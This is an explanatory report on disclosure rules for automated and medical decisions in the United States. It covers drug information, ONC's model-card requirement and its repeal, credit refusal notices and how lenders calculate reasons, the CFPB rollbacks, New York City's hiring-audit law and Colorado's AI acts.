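The first three results come from a trial with 231 participants and the last from a trial with 219. In the statin trial, 65% of people given the small print overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. For a drug that prevents two heart attacks per 100 people, that would mean believing it prevents 20 or more.

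These effects are very large, far larger than those of calorie counts on menus. But the trials covered only four drugs, measured understanding and hypothetical choices, and didn't test whether anyone's health improved. The small print used for comparison was also easy to improve on. Still, the trials show that ordinary people can use numerical information about a drug if somebody sets it out well, which weakens the argument that only a professional can make sense of it.

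In a larger trial, published in 2011, Schwartz and Woloshin tested the effect of a one-sentence explanation. They asked 2,944 adults to choose between a cholesterol drug that had reduced heart attacks in trials and one that had only lowered cholesterol. Without an explanation, 59% chose the first drug. When the researchers added that lower cholesterol might not mean fewer heart attacks, 71% chose it.

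#### The one-page proposal

The government has been trying to improve written information for patients for more than 40 years. According to Citeline's *US Patient Medical Information Rule*, the FDA tried to require it in 1980, but the incoming Reagan administration withdrew the rule. In 1996 Congress left the job to the private sector and set a target that 95% of people with new prescriptions would receive useful information by 2006. When researchers sent people to pharmacies with prescriptions in 2008, 94% received a leaflet, but only about three quarters of the leaflets met a minimum standard.

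In 2023 the FDA tried again with a proposed rule, *Medication Guides*, that would require drug companies to produce a one-page document called Patient Medication Information, with the same headings for every drug. It would cover prescription drugs and blood transfusions for outpatients, and the FDA intended it to replace the current medication guides. The FDA would approve each page, which it doesn't do for the leaflets pharmacies use now. The page would be much shorter than most medication guides, but the proposal didn't require the figures on benefits that made the drug facts box useful.

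In September 2025 the FDA listed the rule among its long-term actions, a category for rules that an agency doesn't expect to advance within a year. Patients still depend on the existing guides and leaflets, and on whatever their doctors tell them.

### A model card inside the medical record

Hospitals use predictive tools to estimate, for example, which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or are likely to return soon after going home. A doctor who sees a high score can order a test or start treatment. The patient usually doesn't know that software has scored them.

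The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a federal certification programme for health records software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors had such software. Since the start of 2025, a 2024 rule known as HTI-1 has required its developers to provide 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each predictive tool they supply.

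The facts included who built the tool, who paid for it, what it was for, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer monitored it. *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from HIMSS, an association for health technology professionals, explains that the developer could show these facts directly or put them behind a link in the software. They had to be in plain language. A doctor could open this model card from the medical record and read it while deciding what to do about a score.

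#### A sepsis alert in practice

A widely used sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, illustrates what such a card could and couldn't do. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. They measured how often the model rated a patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but the model scored 63% at Michigan.

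About 7% of the patients developed sepsis. Out of every 1,000 patients, the model would have raised alerts for roughly 180, of whom 23 would have developed sepsis. It would have missed the other 47 who developed it. Epic later revised the model.

If a hospital committee had seen Epic's figures along with details of the patients they were based on, it could have asked whether its own patients were similar and insisted on a local test. It might then have rejected the tool or changed the threshold for an alert. A nurse looking at a single alert would have learned from Michigan's figures only that about one in eight alerts was correct.

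*Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, published by the Association of Health Care Journalists, describes a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the survey and found that 61% of those hospitals had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. About a quarter of all hospitals were therefore using predictive models without a local accuracy check, and these hospitals most needed the developer's own account.

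### The decision to remove it

In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove the source attributes, along with a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. Developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC had once estimated that the rule could save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading to better sepsis tools. It now said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at the information or that the rule had improved care.

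ONC also had reasons unrelated to readership. Developers in the certification programme thought it unfair that technology companies outside it could sell similar tools without meeting the same requirements. The Trump administration had also ordered agencies to review rules connected with the previous administration's AI policy.

The claim about clinicians is believable, given how doctors treat drug alerts, but the evidence for it is weak. The claim came from the trade association of the companies that had to pay for compliance, and clinicians had been able to use the information for less than a year when ONC made its proposal. ONC cited no survey or usage records on this point, and a lack of public evidence doesn't show much if nobody has published a study. The same proposal cites Epic's count of 66 million medications that its customers had reconciled using a different function. Software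 companies can evidently record what clinicians click on, so ONC could have asked them how often anyone opened the source attributes.

Experimental evidence gives some support to ONC's doubts about bedside use. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses for patients on a computer.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that doctors moved their doses towards the AI's suggestions, but that a simple explanation of which factors had mattered most made no further difference. Doctors who found the explanations useful weren't noticeably more influenced by them. The explanations concerned individual suggestions, though, while most source attributes describe the tool as a whole.

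ONC received many objections. In a February letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the main readers were hospital teams who buy tools and check their safety. If they are right, ONC was counting the wrong readers, since a committee might open the card once before buying a tool that scores 50,000 patients.

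ONC retreated on other parts of the proposal. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC had wanted to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes only 14. The rule still removes the source attributes and the risk management requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, or $108 million a year. Only part of that comes from removing the AI requirements.

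The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Developers still have to provide the information until then.

#### What hospitals can still find out

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals ask for the same 31 facts in their contracts. A large hospital group will probably get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who knows what to ask. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher profit margins were already more likely to test their models.

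ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But according to Nonalgorithmic, many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For those tools, hospitals can no longer count on a federal rule to make developers describe how well the tools work.

Even a complete card wouldn't have covered what happens after a hospital starts using a tool. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas in the first three months. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%.

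The problem became visible because somebody recorded both the AI's answer and the final decision. HTI-1 never covered this programme, and a description of the software's training data wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### Doctors as intermediaries for AI

HTI-1 gave patients no information directly, so they could benefit from it only if hospitals or doctors did. Patients seem fairly comfortable with that arrangement. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, some participants who tried labels for medical AI expected their clinician to explain the information. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* describes experiments with labels for an AI device in cardiology. Participants were most willing to use the device if a clinician oversaw it, a regulator had approved it, it performed well and it added something to their care. They gave less weight to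 how the developer had validated it.

These preferences rely heavily on the clinician. A doctor who prescribes a drug has usually studied pharmacology and can read the prescribing information, but a doctor who follows a sepsis score may know little about machine learning, may not have chosen the tool, and will soon have no federal guarantee of access to information about how the developer tested it. The doctor still knows the patient and can overrule the score, so part of the case for relying on an intermediary still holds, even though the doctor is much less "learned" about the tool than about a drug. People who ask a chatbot for medical advice at home have no intermediary, which matters in lawsuits over missing chatbot warnings.

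California has nevertheless written a version of the drug rule into its AI law. Since January 2025, clinics and hospitals there have had to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and how to reach a human. They don't have to if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message first.

That is a reasonable exchange if the professional reads carefully. Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation by having 20 primary care doctors answer patients' messages using drafts presented as AI-written. Four of the drafts contained errors that could have harmed a patient. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The sample is small, and doctors may take more care with real patients. But the California law wouldn't have required anyone to tell a patient who received one of those messages that AI wrote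 it, because a doctor had reviewed it.

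## Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, whether a loan officer, a table of points or a machine-learning model made the decision. Unlike clinics in California, they can't avoid sending a notice by having a professional check the software's work.

Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, called Regulation B. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) summarises predictions by Congress and the courts about what the notices would achieve. Lenders would be less willing to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. Applicants would learn how to improve their chances, and could correct a lender that had relied on false information.

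### Who gets a notice and when

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. It must normally put a refusal in writing. It can give the reasons straight away or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The lender then has 30 days to answer a request. If both sides take the full time, the applicant gets the reasons 120 days after applying.

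The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. It can apply to someone who only asks whether they would qualify. For example, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, counts it as a refusal when a lender looks at a person's details and says it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy.

Some applicants do not automatically get written reasons for a refusal. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its reasons orally. When two people apply together, the lender has to notify only one of them under this rule, even if the other's record caused the refusal. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

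#### The credit bureau's part

Lenders often rely on credit bureaus, companies that collect people's borrowing records and sell reports on them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates these reports. Under one of its sections, the U.S. Code's *§ 1681k. Public record information for employment purposes*, a bureau that sends an employer damaging public records, such as arrests or unpaid court judgments, must either tell the person at the time or keep strict procedures to ensure that such records are complete and up to date. Good procedures probably protect more people than a letter would, but someone whose record is still wrong gets no early warning.

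If a lender refuses someone credit even partly because of a credit report, the U.S. Code requires it to notify that person, in addition to giving the reasons for refusal it must give under a separate law.

| | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The lender refuses credit or worsens its terms, whatever information it used | The lender does so at least partly because of a credit report |
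| What the applicant learns | The principal reasons, or how to ask for them | Any credit score the lender used, what lowered it, and which bureau supplied the report |
| What the applicant can do next | Correct the lender, or improve their finances and reapply | Get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute errors with the bureau |

The two sets of deadlines are poorly coordinated. An applicant who waits 40 days before asking for reasons might receive them on day 70, ten days after losing the right to this free copy of the report.

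The lender must also tell the applicant that the credit bureau didn't make the decision and can't explain it. Because the two have separate roles, mistakes are more awkward to correct. If the report contains a default that never happened, the lender knows that the default led to the refusal, but the bureau holds the record, so the applicant has to dispute it with the bureau and then go back to the lender. The CFPB's sample notices include the right to dispute the report, but no commitment that the lender will reconsider the refusal.

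Some applicants get a loan, but on worse terms than they wanted. If an applicant accepts a lender's counteroffer, Regulation B doesn't require a notice of refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act partly fills this gap. A lender that uses a credit report to set terms materially worse than those it gives many other customers must tell the borrower so and disclose the credit score. This requirement doesn't apply to people who got the specific terms they applied for, so a borrower who asked for an expensive loan may never learn that others paid less.

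### How specific a reason has to be

A lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons, and these must be the factors it actually considered. It can't just write that the applicant's score was too low or that the application didn't meet its internal policies. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters, one of which has a checklist of 23 common reasons and a space for others. A lender can't just tick the closest reason. For example, if it counts only references from banks, it must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". Otherwise, an applicant with good references from finance companies might get another one, which the lender wouldn't count.

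Listing what lowered the applicant's credit score isn't enough to explain a refusal. A large card balance may have lowered the score even though the lender refused the loan because the applicant earned too little. If software and a person both assess the application, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the software rates the application as borderline and a loan officer then turns it down, the reasons must come from both stages.

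However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that meaning, but another example in the commentary is "age of automobile". An old car might break down, and a new one loses value quickly, so the applicant may not know whether the car was too old or too new. They can still check whether the lender has the right year for the car, but they would find it much harder to argue that the lender gave its age too much weight.

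### Calculating the reasons

Many lenders add up points for different parts of an application and refuse anyone below a pass mark. Every factor contributes to the total, so the lender needs a way to decide which ones were the principal reasons. The commentary describes two methods, which compare the applicant with either the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or the average for all applicants.

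Suppose the pass mark is 240 and an applicant scores 220. "Credit use" is the share of their available credit they have already borrowed, and "file length" is how long they have had a credit record.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 150 | 155 | 5 | 172 | 22 |
| Credit use | 30 | 48 | 18 | 42 | 12 |
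| File length | 40 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 220 | 243 | 23 | 259 | 39 |

One method gives credit use as the first reason and the other gives payment history, and both methods are lawful. The commentary also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to either, so lenders have a wide choice of which reasons to give when the two methods produce different ones. One sample letter lists the reasons the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants", without specifying which applicants.

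In this example, comparison with people who narrowly passed would slightly mislead someone who wants to reapply, although it seems more useful to them because they only have to reach the pass mark. If they raised their credit use score from 30 to 48, matching the people who narrowly passed, they would have 238 points and the lender would refuse them again. Raising their payment history score to the average for all applicants would give them 242, which is enough. But a better payment history takes a long time to build, whereas a person with some savings can pay off a card this month.

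#### An error that disappears

The choice of method matters even more if the lender has made a mistake. Suppose the applicant's payment history score is 150 only because the record contains a default that never happened. The false default caused the refusal, because without it the applicant would score 175, for a total of 245, and get the loan.

Under the first method, though, payment history is only 5 points below the average for people who narrowly passed, while credit use is 18 points below. A lender that gave only one reason would give credit use, so the applicant would pay off a card and never learn about the default from the notice. The rule forbids leaving out a principal reason, but the lender could argue that a shortfall of 5 points isn't one. Both methods compare the applicant with other people, whereas finding an error requires comparing the lender's record with the truth. Listing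 both factors would be safer, and the free credit report gives the applicant another chance to spot the mistake.

A public document could help more here than it did with the 2% error rate. If the lender published its full table of points, the applicant could work out from their own details that they should have scored 245, and see that something was wrong. They would still need their own file to find the false entry. This works only if the calculation is simple, and a lender may not want to show competitors and dishonest applicants exactly how it awards points.

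### When the factors interact

In a table of points, each factor adds the same amount whatever the others are. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others. For example, a model might subtract 10 points for a short credit file and 20 for heavy credit use, but 60 for both together, because people who borrow heavily soon after getting their first card often struggle to repay. It isn't obvious how many of those 60 points to attribute to each factor.

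The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, measures how much each factor contributed to a credit refusal by adding the factors one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes.

| Order | Points lost to the short file | Points lost to heavy credit use |
|---|---|---|
| Short file first | 10 | 50 |
| Heavy credit use first | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 25 | 35 |

Credit use would therefore be the first reason. The two averages add up to the full 60 points, so the method leaves nothing unexplained.

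A lender that uses Shapley values still has to choose which people to compare the applicant with. To measure a factor's effect, the software has to replace the applicant's value with something else, usually values from a comparison group. In the simple table of points above, each factor adds a fixed amount, so the order of the factors makes no difference and the Shapley values equal the shortfalls in the table. They would be 5, 18 and 0 against people who narrowly passed, and 22, 12 and 5 against all applicants.

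The exact calculation also grows very quickly with the number of factors. Each factor can be included or left out, so a model with 30 factors has more than a billion combinations to test. Software for large models generally has to approximate the calculation, so the reasons may be estimates.

#### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval. Suppose an applicant loses 60 points for combining heavy credit use with a short credit file, which leaves them 45 points short. If they reduced their credit use, they would lose only 10 points for the short file, so their score would rise by 50 and they would pass. A longer file alone would raise it by only 40, and they would still fail. The lender could tell them that lower credit use would have been enough.

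If the applicant were only 30 points short, either change would work, and the lender would have to choose which to mention. It might want to suggest the smaller change, but there is no natural way to compare paying off $2,000 with waiting two years. Someone with a steady income might find it easier to pay off the debt, while someone with no spare money might have to wait.

Changing one factor can also affect another. Taking out a second card would reduce the share of available credit in use, but it would also add an application to the person's record and lower the average age of their accounts. Advice that assumes nothing else will change might therefore fail when the person follows it. The lender may also have changed its model or raised its pass mark by the time they reapply.

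Regulation B doesn't require lenders to tell applicants what change would have led to approval. A lender can meet its duty by giving "credit use" as the reason, without saying how much less borrowing would have been enough.

#### Explaining a model with a simpler model

Some lenders use a model too complicated to explain directly and rely on separate software to work out the reasons afterwards. The CFPB warned in a note to its 2022 circular that such explanations are approximations and that the lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible for the least interpretable models.

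Suppose a lender refuses 300,000 people and explains the refusals with a simpler model that agrees with the real one on 95% of them. In the other 15,000 cases, the simpler model would have approved the loan, so its reasons for refusal can't be right. The lender can find these cases by comparing the two models' decisions. Cases in which the simpler model also refused the loan, but for a different reason, are harder to find. The lender would have to change the factor named in the notice and see whether the real model's score moved as expected. Applicants can't run either check, and they can't tell from the notice or the 95% figure whether the reasons they were given are accurate.

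The circular's main conclusion was that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Not understanding their own model is no defence. A lender therefore has to consider the notice when it chooses a model. It might reject a slightly more accurate model that it can't explain, or ask the developer for better documentation before buying. Even applicants who throw the notice away could benefit from a lender that understands its own system, although a less accurate model may wrongly turn some applicants down.

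### The CFPB withdraws its guidance

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the same reasoning to the checklist in the sample letters. Lenders using AI couldn't rely on the list if its reasons didn't accurately describe why they had refused the loan.

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 documents, including another circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. The bureau argued that guidance had often placed burdens on companies without going through the proper rulemaking process. It wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce those burdens. The bureau didn't single out the AI circulars as mistaken, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

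The legal duty didn't change, so a lender that can't explain its model is in much the same legal position as before. The Act still requires specific reasons, and the rule still forbids lenders from citing only a low score. Appendix C already banned ticking the closest listed reason, and the commentary already required reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Neither has an exception for complicated models.

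Lenders no longer have the bureau's explicit warning about approximations or its clearest statement that complexity is no excuse. They also have less reason to fear the bureau, which announced that it was cutting its enforcement back to what the law requires and pointed out that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. Applicants can sue too, and the bureau took part of its account of the notice's purposes from a 1983 case that a refused applicant brought against General Motors' finance company. But applicants are unlikely to sue over inaccurate reasons if they don't know the reasons are inaccurate.

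### Accurate reasons for unequal refusals

Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years, and sends each of them a notice that accurately gives "length of residence" as the reason. If people in one racial group move more often because more of them rent, the rule will exclude more of them, including many who would have repaid. As in the earlier example of two groups, none of them could discover this from their own notice.

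Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test" for such cases, also called disparate impact, which courts had developed in employment law. Under this test, a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if a neutral rule disadvantaged a protected group more than others. The lender could defend the rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless another approach would have met that need about as well with less unequal results. In this example, the lender might have been able to use applicants' records of paying rent instead.

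The CFPB removed the test in a final rule published on April 22, 2026. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau takes the position that the Act doesn't recognise disparate impact. Under the new commentary, a neutral factor is unlawful only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people on that basis. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau will no longer use this kind of statistical analysis to look for discrimination under the Act.

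*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, confirms that the CFPB's rule does not change adverse action notices, so applicants get the same letters as before. Campaigners could still compare thousands of refusals and show that the residence rule excludes one group three times as often, but under the new reading they would also have to prove intent.

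Intent is particularly hard to prove when nobody chose the factor. A developer might give a model hundreds of facts about past borrowers and use it to find the ones that predict repayment. If the model uses length of residence, there may be no email or meeting in which anyone discussed race. The National Fair Housing Alliance included lenders' algorithms among its concerns when it sued over the rule.

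Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, cites 2023 figures showing that mortgage lenders refused applicants of colour more often than white applicants, even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size. Rouzer was announcing a lawsuit on behalf of the plaintiffs' lawyers. A gap of this kind gives a regulator a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that any one lender discriminated.

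#### The argument in court

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington on May 27, 2026. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on July 21. Written arguments are scheduled through January 12, 2027, according to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in federal court in Boston on October 29.

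The dispute is mostly about how to read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court decided that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their wording refers to the consequences of an action and not only to the state of mind behind it. The CFPB argues that the Act has no such wording. NCLC replies that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, that Congress had the employment cases in mind, and that regulators under both parties accepted the effects test for about 50 years.

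The Act's legislative history favours the plaintiffs more clearly than its wording does. Even the old version of Regulation B based the test on that history rather than on any particular phrase in the Act. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. But judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law, so the CFPB's reversal doesn't settle the question.

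Borrowers still have other ways to challenge unequal results. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its rule on disparate impact. Some states, including New York and Massachusetts, have strong credit discrimination laws that can also cover car loans and credit cards. Whether a person refused a car loan has a claim may therefore depend on the state, even though the notice is the same.

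#### Reasons that nobody adds up

If lenders had to report their reasons for each refusal in a standard form, those reasons could provide evidence of a pattern. For example, a researcher might find that a bank cites poor collateral twice as often when it refuses businesses owned by women. The CFPB had planned to collect reasons for refusal as part of its data on small-business lending, but on May 1, 2026 it dropped that plan, along with its plan to collect data on prices. It argued that collecting the extra data would make loans more expensive and possibly harder to get.

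A business can still find out why a lender turned it down. Anyone outside the lender will find it harder to learn whether other businesses were given the same reason, since they would have to persuade enough owners to share their refusal letters.

### People who never apply

A lender can also avoid customers without refusing them. It might advertise its best loans only to certain people on social media, or open no branches in Black neighbourhoods. People who never see the offer don't apply, so the lender makes no decision about them and owes them no notice.

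Regulation B used to cover acts and practices that could discourage people from applying for credit because of race or another protected characteristic. Since July it has covered only statements and images that the lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of such a characteristic. The CFPB wanted to concentrate on statements that show an intention to discriminate, rather than ones that only give a bad impression. NCLC expects more lenders to steer some groups away from their best products as a result.

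A person who doesn't see an advert has nothing to dispute and no reason to suspect that the advert exists. To find out, somebody would have to compare what different people saw, as Sweeney did with Google's adverts, or obtain the lender's instructions to the advertising company.

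## Notices for automated decisions in New York City and Colorado

Credit law doesn't cover hiring, so an American employer can usually turn down an applicant without giving a reason. New York City and Colorado have tried to give people more information when software helps make such decisions. New York City requires a published audit and a notice to candidates. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required internal assessments, public statements and personal notices, then replaced it in 2026 with one that relies mostly on notices.

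### New York's audits and notices

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores, ranks or recommends people for a job or promotion, since July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the software and which qualifications or characteristics the software will assess.

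The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose the tool selects 200 of 400 white applicants and 60 of 150 Black applicants for an interview. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring practice deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone who sued could use that ratio as evidence.

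The audit may not describe the employer's own hiring well. Under the city's rules, an employer that has never used a tool can rely on results from companies that have. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.9 across all its customers might have one of 0.6 at a company with an unusual mix of jobs.

Employers must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them, but they can do this by posting one notice for all applicants on the careers page of their website. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Both of the law's disclosures come too early to explain a rejection, and no one has to tell rejected candidates how the tool rated them.

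### What 391 employers posted

In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and notices. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters see a score next to each CV can say that the CV counts for more. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing posted on an employer's website can't tell whether the law requires anything to be there.

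The audit and notice duties both depend on the same judgement, which the employer makes privately. An employer that decides its recruiters have the final say can omit both documents, and no candidate is likely to find out that it used a tool. If the duties had depended on separate judgements, each document could have helped to enforce the requirement for the other. A candidate who received a notice but couldn't find an audit would have had a reason to complain, and a journalist who found an audit could have asked why candidates hadn't been notified.

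This discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the high ratios.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls did not reach the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

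Potential cases aren't proven violations, since the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But the low number of complaints, two in a city with millions of workers, probably reflects candidates' lack of knowledge more than employers' compliance. People can complain only if they know a tool affected them, and under this law they generally find that out from the employer.

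### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's first law covered more decisions and required much more of companies. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems.

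A deployer had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data, performance and any foreseeable risk of discrimination. The attorney general could have demanded a copy, but no one else could have obtained one under the state's open records law. The public would have seen only a website summary of the kinds of systems the deployer used, how it managed the risk of discrimination and what information it collected.

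The law also required each deployer to tell people directly, before a decision about them, that it was using AI (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give that person the principal reasons, a chance to correct false data and a chance to appeal.

This was close to the layered system that Kaminski and Malgieri favour, but it never took effect. Colorado postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). By then xAI had sued to block it and the US Department of Justice had joined the suit. Governor Jared Polis had complained about its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it.

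### What the 2026 act kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" a decision in most of the same areas.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No new duty, though existing discrimination law applies |
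| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Summary on the deployer's website | Required | Dropped |
| Notice before the decision | Sent directly to the person, with a description of the system | A general public notice is enough |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the AI's contribution, and the type and source of the data | A description of the decision and the tool's role, within 30 days |
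| Type and source of the data | In the notice | On request, if the developer has supplied the information |
| Correction | Any incorrect personal data the system processed | Inaccurate facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Trade secrets | The deployer must say that it is withholding something, and on what basis | The deployer must say that it is withholding something |

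The new act is better in a few respects. It sets a deadline for the notice after a decision, which the old act did not, and it defines human review properly. The reviewer must have training, access to the main evidence and the power to overturn the decision, and must not simply defer to the software.

However, Colorado's advance notice is now very similar to New York's. A deployer can meet this duty with a prominent public notice near where people interact with the deployer, such as a link beside an online application form. A general notice can work reasonably well here, because whether a company uses a tool doesn't vary by applicant. But it gives applicants little to act on. The new act drops the 2024 act's requirement that the advance notice mention any right to opt out of profiling under Colorado's privacy law.

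#### Losing the principal reasons

The most important change for individuals is the loss of the principal reasons for a decision. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft rules by the master's student Kerry Thornhill, gives the example of an employer that wants twelve months of relevant experience and whose records show that an applicant has four. An applicant who is told only that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to check, but one who is told about the four months can dispute the record or argue that another job should have counted.

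Suppose the applicant has fourteen months' experience, but the software misread a date. Under the 2026 act, the employer could write that it had decided not to offer an interview and that a recruiter had considered a score from a screening tool. The applicant could then request their data and might spot the error. If the employer took the full 30 days to send the notice and the full 45 days Colorado's privacy law allows to answer the request, the applicant would see the record 75 days after the rejection, when somebody else would probably have the job.

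The applicant could also ask for human review without knowing what went wrong. A careful reviewer would compare the CV with the record and find the missing ten months. The act entitles the employer's reviewer to enough information to understand the principal factors behind the score, but it does not guarantee the same information to the applicant, who is most likely to recognise the mistake.

People refused credit in Colorado are better off, because federal law still entitles them to the principal reasons for the refusal. The Colorado act lets a lender add the state's required information to its federal notice instead of sending two letters.

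#### A general disclosure in place of a notice

Most of Colorado's act doesn't apply to health care providers, but it has a special rule for those that use ADMT to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial help. They must describe the decision and the tool's role, list the types of information used, and explain how to request a correction or a human review. Providers can do this either in a personal notice within 30 days of refusing a patient or in a general disclosure beforehand.

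A patient might receive the general disclosure in a pile of admission papers in March. If the hospital refuses them a discount in June because its records show an income of $90,000 instead of $30,000, they would need the instructions in that disclosure, but the act doesn't require the hospital to repeat them.

A notice in June wouldn't have had to include the $90,000 figure either. The act only requires a notice to list the types of information used, such as "income", and these are much the same for every patient. Without the notice, the patient mainly loses a timely reminder of how to challenge the decision. A general document can replace a personal notice fairly easily because the notice contains so little about the person.

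### What only the developer knows

Most employers and landlords buy their software, so they may not have the facts they are supposed to pass on.

| Fact | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
| How much weight the recruiter gave the score | Deployer |
| What the applicant wrote on the form | Deployer |
| Data the tool obtained elsewhere, such as from a data broker | Developer |
| Which version of the tool produced the score | Developer, if the tool runs on its servers |
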